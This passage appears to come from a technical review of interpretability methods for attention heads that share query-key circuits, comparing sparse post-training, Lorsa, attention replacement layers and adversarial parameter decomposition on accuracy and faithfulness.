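In almost every version they tried, roughly 1,000 induction features made nearly all of the useful contribution to the scores, however many features were available. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were mostly dead. When they trained on several heads and allowed negative weights, half of the other features raised the scores and half lowered them, with no net effect on the error. They found this puzzling because the penalties should discourage useless features.

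The induction features were usually easy to interpret and often did something more specific than repeat a token. Different features handled surnames, syllables in words that start with C or K, and words for directions.

A few one-dimensional terms were not enough here, though Franco and Crovella often needed only two or three. Their test was much easier to pass because they selected cases in which a head concentrated on a single token in one narrow task, and explained only that token's score. Jermyn and colleagues had to reproduce the head's whole attention pattern, including how it divided its attention among the other tokens. A sparse explanation of one score is therefore weak evidence that the head has a sparse rule for attending.

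Jermyn and colleagues suspected that one-dimensional features are too restrictive, although poor training could also explain the failure. They planned to continue with features that have several dimensions on each side. Lee and colleagues' results support this choice, since a head that matches objects by identity uses nine or ten dimensions, which one-dimensional features could only represent in pieces.

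For heads that share a QK circuit, the variant with several heads would be no more informative than the other variants, because these heads have the same attention pattern and the same weights fit all of them equally well. The variant is better suited to heads whose circuits only partly overlap. For example, it could find one pair of features that makes several heads attend to recent tokens, as Bushnaq and colleagues' shared query component does, and other pairs that affect only one of the heads. But the learned weights are hard to interpret as long as many features cancel one another.

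### Combining the parts with a head's values

All of these methods explain only attention, so a researcher who wants to know which part of a score matters to one member of a QK-sharing group must also consider what that member reads from each position.

In the earlier example, heads A, B and C share the attention pattern (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and have the values (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Suppose the scores that produce this pattern are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, and an SVD splits them into two parts. The first singular direction contributes only the first position's score, and the second contributes the other two.

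| Head | Activation | Without the first direction | Without the second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Head A depends on the first direction, head B on the second, and head C on neither. For all three heads, ACC++ would select the first direction as the reason for attending to the first position.

One could adapt the method to calculate each candidate's contribution to the head's activation instead of to an attention weight. The integral would then weight a candidate's effect at each position by the value there minus the activation, as in the derivative of $z$. The stopping rule would also have to change, because removing a candidate can raise a head's activation, as it does for head B.

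For original heads with identical patterns, the result would be as arbitrary as the division of values between them.

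## Retraining or rebuilding attention layers to separate heads

A researcher who wants a separate explanation for each head in a QK-sharing group can retrain the model or build a replacement with different QK circuits. The researcher can also keep the original weights but divide them into parts without regard to the boundaries between heads.

### Training a model to attend less often

The researchers behind *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* fine-tuned ordinary language models until almost all of their attention weights were exactly zero. Since a softmax never produces a weight of zero, they added a gate $g_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, which equals 1 when open and 0 when closed. The head's output at position $i$ becomes

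$$\sum_j g_{ij} A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-q_i \cdot k_j)} .$$

The gate opens 99.3 percent of the time when the dot product is 5 and 0.7 percent of the time when it is −5. The gate uses the head's existing queries and keys, so the pretrained weights fit the new layer unchanged.

The remaining weights don't have to add up to one, so a head can attend to nothing. This probably explains why the sparse GPT-2 model hardly uses the first token for spare attention. From layer 5 onwards, its attention to that token is close to zero, while the ordinary model's stays high.

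Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. It increases the weight on closing gates, relative to prediction, when the loss is below the target, and reduces that weight when the loss rises above it.

GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent. In a 64-token text, a head can attend between 2,080 pairs of positions, so 0.22 percent is about five pairs per head.

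To see how this affects circuit tracing, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on the ordinary and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. They measured how much of each edge passes through a component by blocking every path through it and subtracting the remaining attribution from the original. To account for 90 percent of an edge's attribution, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs, where each pair is one head attending from one position to another. Most of the simplification therefore comes from heads attending to fewer positions. The calculation for a graph took minutes instead of hours because a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

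This measure counts a path through two heads in full for each head, so the scores can add up to more than the strength of the edge. The problem is smaller if few heads work in sequence. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the connection from "large" to the answer "small", while the ordinary model needed more than forty. All five attended directly from the last position to "large", so their contributions add up without double counting.

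But judging by their attention, these five heads also do the same thing on this prompt. The researchers report that features for text in quotation marks or brackets mainly drive the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" drive the keys. This explains the attention of the five heads as a set. Training discourages duplicates, because two heads that attend to the same position have two open gates where one head would have one. A single head can replace them only if its OV circuit has enough dimensions for both outputs.

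A circuit found in the sparse model may not exist in the original. On the name task and a task about comparing years, 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both models. The overlap between individual attention connections was only 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. The researchers wanted the model to reorganise its computation, so they don't present this as a failure. But someone studying the original GPT-2 would need to test whether the sparse circuit exists there.

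The mismatch would not matter if a developer used the sparse model itself. Its predictions are nearly as good as the ordinary model's. In a preliminary test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a sparse version retrieved a hidden passkey from long texts with 92.2 percent accuracy, compared with 92.5 percent for the ordinary version.

### A QK circuit for each Lorsa head

He et al. call the shared circuits a significant limitation of Lorsa and hope that future versions will have more independent QK circuits, each of lower dimension. The formula given earlier for parameters per head, $2D + 2Dd/G$, gives the number of parameters the alternatives would need for one layer of Pythia-160M, with 6,144 Lorsa heads and a width of 768.

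| Heads per QK circuit | QK dimension | Separate QK circuits | Parameters in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 96 | 19 million |
| 16 | 64 | 384 | 47 million |
| 1 | 64 | 6,144 | 613 million |
| 1 | 6 | 6,144 | 66 million |
| 1 | 1 | 6,144 | 19 million |

Giving every Lorsa head its own full-sized query-key circuit takes 32 times as many parameters as the standard design. Most Lorsa heads are inactive, so a researcher could discard those before giving the rest separate circuits, but knowing only that most are inactive guarantees just that the total falls below 307 million parameters. Keeping to the standard design's 19 million parameters would leave 189 heads. Each head writes in one direction, so 189 heads could not reproduce an output that varies in several hundred dimensions.

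Smaller circuits look more promising, especially if Luger and colleagues are right that most attention behaviours need only two to six QK dimensions. But the loss of accuracy below 64 dimensions, described earlier, is evidence against them. Those tests, by He and colleagues, used a fixed $4D$ parameters per head, so the number of heads per circuit had to equal the dimension. Halving the dimension therefore doubled the number of separate circuits, but having more circuits did not make up for each one being smaller.

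These tests gave every head in a layer the same dimension. If a few behaviours, such as induction, need large circuits and most do not, a layer with circuits of several sizes might avoid the loss. The designer would have to choose how many circuits of each size to include, or find a way to learn the sizes during training.

Untying the heads would not guarantee correct explanations either. Moderate sharing did not reduce accuracy, so a training objective that compares only outputs puts little pressure on heads to learn different circuits. If features M and T from the earlier example nearly always occur together, two untied heads could each respond to both, just as the tied heads did. Untying allows the heads to learn different circuits, but the training data must also include examples where M and T occur separately.

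### A penalty that decides where to split

The layer of simple heads that Anthropic's researchers trained, which Jermyn and colleagues call an attention replacement layer, differs from Lorsa in that it doesn't fix the dimension of the OV circuits. A penalty on complexity is supposed to make each head as large as its behaviour requires. For each head, it is

$$\left[ \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \right]^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1,$$

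where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Computing it directly is expensive, but penalising the squared sizes of the two factor matrices, such as $W_Q$ and $W_K$, has the same minimum.

The exponent determines whether splitting a head lowers the penalty. This example compares four independent skip-trigrams with an induction behaviour. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if the current word is 'in' and 'keep' came earlier, predict 'mind'", and each one here needs one QK dimension and one OV dimension. The induction behaviour needs four dimensions in each circuit, because any of its matches can occur with any of the words it copies. If every singular value is 1 and $\beta = 0.75$, the total penalties are as follows.

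| Behaviour | Arrangement | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Four skip-trigrams | One head | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 |
| Four skip-trigrams | Four heads | 4 × (1 × 1)^0.75 = 4 |
| Induction | One head | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 |
| Induction | Four heads with the same QK circuit | 4 × (4 × 1)^0.75 = 11.3 |

Separate heads are more efficient for the skip-trigrams, but induction is more efficient in a single head. Splitting the skip-trigrams would not improve efficiency if $\beta$ were 1/2, and splitting induction would not reduce it if $\beta$ were 1.

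The last row describes a small QK-sharing group. For any $\beta$ below 1, two heads with the same QK circuit have a higher penalty than one head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs. A layer at the minimum would therefore contain no QK-sharing groups, and so no credit to divide within them. Lorsa needs such groups because each of its heads can write in only one direction.

However, the penalty could make the mistake with M and T more likely. Suppose the two features are perpendicular directions with an activation of 1. In the original model, two heads each give a score of 4 for one feature, for a total penalty of 2 × (4 × 1)^0.75 = 5.7. A single head that adds 2 to the score for each feature has a QK nuclear norm of 2.8 and an OV nuclear norm of 2, so its penalty is 3.7. If the features rarely occur apart, the single head's extra output error may be too small to offset its lower penalty.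 Training could then favor the single head, even though it attends for different reasons than the original model.

Jermyn and colleagues never got far enough to test these predictions properly. They found replacement heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They mainly suspect that they had not optimised the training well. Large numbers of heads were hard to run efficiently, and they had no clear measure for comparing the results of several possible loss functions and settings. They still think the approach could work, though not easily, and they moved on to simpler experiments that each address one part of the problem, including QK diagonalization.

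### Replacing attention and MLPs together

OpenMOSS built complete replacement models for circuit tracing that combine Lorsa layers for attention with transcoders for the MLPs. Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia can generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B. Because each attention step appears as a node in the graph, an edge no longer has to represent every possible chain of heads between two transcoder features.

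When a user selects a Lorsa node, one panel shows the marginal totals and feature pairs discussed earlier, and a separate display shows the head's z patterns on texts where it was most active. The user can see why a position received attention and how much it contributed to the activation, but has to work out how the two are related.

Whether different nodes have separate QK circuits matters for reading these lists, but neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's release page mentions it. Neuronpedia's page for one layer, *24-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, displays "No Configuration Found" where the settings would normally appear.

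Given the layer's size, its heads almost certainly share QK circuits. The layer has 16,384 heads, eight times the model's width of 2,048. If each head had its own query and key weights with the original heads' dimension of 128, the layer would have about 8.7 billion parameters, five times as many as all of Qwen3-1.7B. OpenMOSS could have avoided sharing by using very small QK circuits, but its tests on Pythia are evidence against this.

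The size of the groups is less certain. OpenMOSS's suggested rule would give this layer 128 QK circuits, each shared by 128 heads. OpenMOSS's example configuration for a larger Lorsa layer has only 16 circuits, which in this layer would mean 1,024 heads per group. A user could look for sharing directly by comparing two neighbouring nodes that are active at the same position. If they share a circuit, each feature pair's contribution to the same attention score must be identical for both nodes.

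Until someone documents the settings, it is safest to read each list as the attention explanation for a whole group. Replacing both kinds of layer also combines the errors of the two replacements, which could build up across layers as they did in the two designs that Kamath and colleagues rejected.

### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire described a different approach, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It splits each weight matrix into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small remainder covers whatever the parts miss, so the sum always exactly equals the original matrix.

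Many sets of parts could add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, the researchers train a second network to estimate how important each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part has an importance of 0, removing some or all of it should not change the model's output. This must hold for any combination of unimportant parts. During training, the researchers remove some combinations at random and search for others that change the output as much as possible.

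The requirement about combinations prevents an error that arose with head loadings. If two parts have large but opposite effects, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all unimportant parts together could miss them. Under this requirement, both count as important because removing just one would change the output.

In the small language model mentioned earlier, which has four layers with six heads each, VPD found about 10,000 parts that the model uses. On average, 205 of them matter at any one token. The number in use stayed almost the same when the number available was raised from half the standard number to four times it. Transcoders keep splitting their features as they grow, so VPD is less likely than they are to split one copying behaviour into hundreds of units.

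In an attention layer, let query part $c$ read the direction $r_c$ and write $u_c^h$ in head $h$, and let key part $c'$ read $\tilde r_{c'}$ and write $\tilde u_{c'}^h$. Apart from the remainder, and leaving out the rotation for position, the score in head $h$ is

$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c, c'} (r_c \cdot x_i)\, \left( u_c^h \cdot \tilde u_{c'}^h \right)\, (\tilde r_{c'} \cdot x_j) .$$

All heads share the first and last factors, and only the middle one depends on the head. The second layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which gives 720 possible pairs. All six heads have the same list of pairs, but each head has its own numbers for them.

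This prevents the mistake with M and T. The M head doesn't read feature T in the original weights, so its terms for T must add up to zero however the method divides the matrices. A Lorsa layer doesn't have this constraint because its query and key weights can differ from the original ones.

The same pair of query and key parts can work differently in different heads. For example, one pair draws attention to punctuation over long distances in one head, but reaches back only a few tokens in two others. In a fourth head, its effect is mild and limited to the most recent tokens. Readers can see these differences in the numbers for each head and distance, but not in the names of the two parts.

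A more selective behaviour detects phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". A query part responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and two key parts respond to words like "it" and "there". Their interactions are strongest in one head, weaker in another, and almost absent in the remaining four. The query part also responds to "was" in "she was", but it usually matters little in that case because no matching word came earlier. A part can therefore be strongly active without being credited for the output. The detector sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

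Each query part has one importance estimate for all the heads it extends over, so its importance at a token could come from any of them. To find out which, a researcher has to remove the part from one head at a time. The method also divides query, key and value weights separately. To connect a reason for attending with the information a head moves, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at which value parts tend to be active together with a key part. This shows an association, but not which value part depends on the attention.

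### Accuracy, faithfulness and separate reasons

The accuracy figures for these methods measure different things. The two methods that report prediction loss can be compared by how much their loss exceeds the original model's.

| Method | Original loss | New loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse post-training, GPT-2 | 3.48 | about 3.50 | 0.02 |
| Sparse post-training, OLMo-7B | 2.25 | about 2.29 | 0.04 |
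| VPD, all parts present, without the remainder | 2.71 | 2.72 | 0.01 |
| VPD, unimportant parts partly removed at random | 2.71 | 2.84 | 0.13 |
| VPD, only parts with importance above 0.5 | 2.71 | 3.02 | 0.31 |

An increase of 0.02 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2 percent less probability, while an increase of 0.31 means about 27 percent less. The sparse models perform better by this measure, but they could perform perfectly and still work differently from the originals. VPD's loss measures how much of the original model's ability remains when a researcher keeps only the parts in the explanation. Lorsa's 11 percent unexplained variance is for the output of an attention layer, so it can't be converted into either figure.

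The measured faithfulness of a decomposition also depends on how hard one tests it. When Bushnaq and colleagues spent 20 steps searching for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant parts, the decomposed model still produced partly sensible text. After 160 steps, the divergence from the original model's predictions had risen from 0.83 to 25, so removing the wrong combination of these parts can do serious damage. They argue that a decomposition should not have to withstand every such attack, but leave open how much it should withstand.

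Even so, VPD is the method most likely to describe the original heads, because its parts come from their weights. So far it has been demonstrated only on a small model with ordinary multi-head attention. OpenMOSS's graphs, by contrast, cover a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the sparse training worked on a 7-billion-parameter model.

VPD can explain two heads' attention differently only if their query and key weights differ, because when the weights are the same, every pair of parts has the same number in both heads. Sparse post-training and Anthropic's penalty could merge such heads into one, but the explanation would describe a new model or layer, and a researcher would still have to check whether it applies to the original.
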